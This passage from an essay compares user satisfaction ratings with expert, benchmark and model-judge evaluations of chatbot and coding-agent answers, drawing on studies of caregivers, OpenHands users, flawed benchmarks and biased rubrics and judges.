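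The first premise is in dispute when the question is moral. Suppose a man asks whether he must care for an elderly father who mistreated him, hoping to hear that he needn't. If a good answer is one that serves his purpose, the chatbot should reassure him. A critic would object that a good answer gives him the reasons that bear on what he ought to do, including unwelcome ones, and that his father's interests count too.

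One could defend the first premise by saying that the man's real purpose is to decide well, but this weakens the other two. He may not know that this is his purpose, and he would need to know what a good decision looks like to tell whether the answer served it. This doesn't make an evaluator the better judge, however. There is no agreed right answer, so an evaluator who scores the chatbot's conclusion is only adding another moral opinion.

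### Caregivers and questions about sick children

Research on medical answers gives the second premise some support. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 191 main caregivers of children in the United States judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about childhood infections. Medical experts had checked the 40 questions for realism, and GPT-4o answered each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver saw three questions with two answers each, giving 1,146 evaluations in total.

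The researchers took eight qualities from existing frameworks for evaluating medical chatbots, most of which rely on experts' views and earlier literature. Caregivers rated their satisfaction with each quality, and with the answer overall, from 1 to 5. The researchers then used an ordinal model to estimate how much an extra point for one quality multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating if the other seven ratings stayed the same.

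| Quality | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth) | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

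If a caregiver had a 50% chance of rating an answer 5 overall, rating it one point higher for usefulness would raise that chance to about 72%, and rating it one point higher for accuracy would raise it to 64%. The difference between these two effects could be random variation. Before seeing any answers, more than 80% of caregivers had rated accuracy and credibility as highly important, but both predicted satisfaction less strongly than thoroughness did.

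The frameworks missed problems that caregivers raised in their comments. Caregivers left 415 negative comments, including 120 about answers being too long and 116 about answers lacking detail. They wanted short answers with particular details, such as which symptoms to watch for, when to see a doctor, the reasons for the advice and its source. One caregiver remarked that vague guidance could delay a trip to the emergency room. An answer could score well for comprehensiveness by covering many aspects of an illness, yet include none of these details.

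The frameworks also score one answer at a time, but some caregivers wanted a brief first answer that they could follow up with questions. A higher score for warmth is not always an improvement, since 37 negative comments called an answer too empathetic, although 77 called one too cold. Disclaimers reassured caregivers when the answer concerned doses or serious symptoms but irritated them when it gave basic facts.

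The study can't support the third premise. "Accuracy" meant how correct an answer seemed, and the researchers had dropped qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as how harmful an answer might be. Some caregivers named WebMD as a source they would trust, but Huang and colleagues warn that such sources are not always accurate. People can know they need a reliable source without being able to recognise one. The caregivers were also judging answers to questions the researchers had compiled, so they were well-informed outside raters. Their ratings show needs that many caregivers share, but not what any one parent wanted when asking a particular question.

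Experts sometimes approve of answers that patients dislike. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers to one set of medical questions an average of 5.00 on all three qualities they rated, while patients' averages ranged from 2.10 to 2.50. The experts' scores did not vary, so the experts may have treated the physicians' answers as the standard. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand, though only five physicians and ten laypeople took part.

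### Software agents in real use

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied people who used OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes, edits and runs code, for their own programming projects. Whenever the agent finished a task, the chat window invited the user to give it one to five stars. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people, but users rated only about 5% of the sessions.

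To make use of the rest, the researchers trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the mood of the user's messages and whether the session included a "push", which uploads code to a project's shared copy. For each version of the agent, they then calculated

estimated rating = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

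where λ, which they estimated from the data, sets how much the predictions count. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1, and the model predicts an average of 4.2 for those same sessions and 4.0 for the unrated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 4.2) = 4.0. If the model overrates every session by the same amount, the error cancels out.

The method assumes that rated sessions are typical of all sessions. Users who left ratings had sent more messages than those who didn't, but the two groups differed little on the other features. If users who left ratings were also easier to please in ways the features don't measure, the formula would not correct for it.

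Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that the predictions narrowed their confidence intervals by 39.5% on average, which is hard to explain. If the correlation between predicted and real ratings is r, this formula can narrow an interval by at most 1 − √(1 − r²). The best model's correlation was 0.29, so the most it could narrow an interval is about 4%. The researchers may have trained the model on some of the ratings it then predicted, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The results that hold with real ratings alone are therefore safer to rely on.

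Users rated the agent about 7.5% lower when it ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 (confidence interval 1.3% to 13.6%). Both models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on each benchmark and in users' ratings of similar work.

| Kind of work | GPT-5's lead in users' ratings | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark |
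|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed automated checks | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Testing code | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | 15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | 14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | 19.0% |

Users and benchmarks favoured different models for three of the seven kinds of work. The paper calls the two sets of differences anti-correlated and gives a correlation of −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another. However, the seven pairs of figures have a correlation of about +0.30, and with so few pairs, any of these values could be due to chance. Some kinds of work had only about 35 ratings, so the smaller differences mean little. The best evidence that users and benchmarks really disagree comes from writing code from scratch.

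Users' behaviour fits their lower ratings of GPT-5. They sent it fewer messages, and 45% of its rated sessions included a code push, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4. People who push an agent's code have usually accepted it, so the ratings probably reflect more than tone. But nobody checked whether the code was correct, so the study cannot show whether the users or the benchmarks were right.

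### Errors in measured quality

Benchmark scores can be wrong because the answer keys contain errors. SWE-Bench Pro takes programming tasks from real projects and grades each solution with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject programs that work. Others check so little that incomplete programs pass.

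The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

A faulty answer key can also change which system scores highest. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting part of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries changed the scores of 16 agents by between −7% and +31% and significantly changed their ranking.

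Even a sound test may leave out what makes an answer usable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. Four people who maintain software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted for how strict they were. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

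Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could usually revise after a review, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could achieve.

Rubrics can include the right criteria but give them the wrong weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points for less essential requirements. Under such a rubric, a report could lose few points for a serious omission and make up for them with good presentation. But GPT-5.5, playing five expert personas, judged which requirements were essential, and human specialists might agree with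 the rubrics' writers instead.

Model judges add biases of their own, and one is a preference for their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found this preference even when names were hidden. On 620 clinical questions, it compared the rank each of eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a model could not appear biased just because it wrote good answers. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

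Removing the rubric left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Using several judges from different companies would reduce this bias, but not a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers. An answer twice as long as another ranked about 1.3 places higher, other things being equal. The physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet clear how much of that advantage the longer answers deserved.

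A user who disagrees with a mistaken evaluator may still be wrong, or right only by luck. A programmer who has run a working program has good evidence against a faulty test that rejects it, but a patient who likes a chatbot's answer has no such evidence that a pharmacist's answer key is out of date.

### Which measure should carry more weight

Users' ratings deserve more weight than evaluators' scores when users can observe what makes an answer good, and less weight when judging the answer takes knowledge they lack.

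| Request | What should carry more weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Poem for a friend | The user's rating | The user knows the friend, and there is no fact for an expert to check |
| Bug fix | Tests and a maintainer's review, then the user's rating after some use | The user notices a crash but may miss a hidden fault |
| Drug interaction | A pharmacist's judgement | A harmless outcome doesn't show that the advice was safe |
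| Contested moral question | Neither the user's rating nor an evaluator's verdict on the conclusion | People disagree about what a good answer is |

For the moral question, evaluators can still check the facts, and people on each side can say whether the answer states their view fairly. The user can report whether the answer helped them think, preferably some time after making the decision.

For many requests, users are better judges of some qualities of an answer and evaluators are better judges of others. A pharmacist can tell whether advice about ibuprofen is right, but a patient is a better judge of whether it is clear. Averaging their scores would be a mistake, because a false answer that scores 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for satisfaction would tie with a true answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for satisfaction. A developer should first discard the answers that the pharmacist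 rejects and then use patients' ratings to choose among the rest.

The developer should also test what patients do with the chosen answer, since Bean and colleagues found that people using a model can do much worse than the model alone. A pharmacist reviewing the text would not see how patients act on it, and patients who misunderstood the advice might still be satisfied with it.
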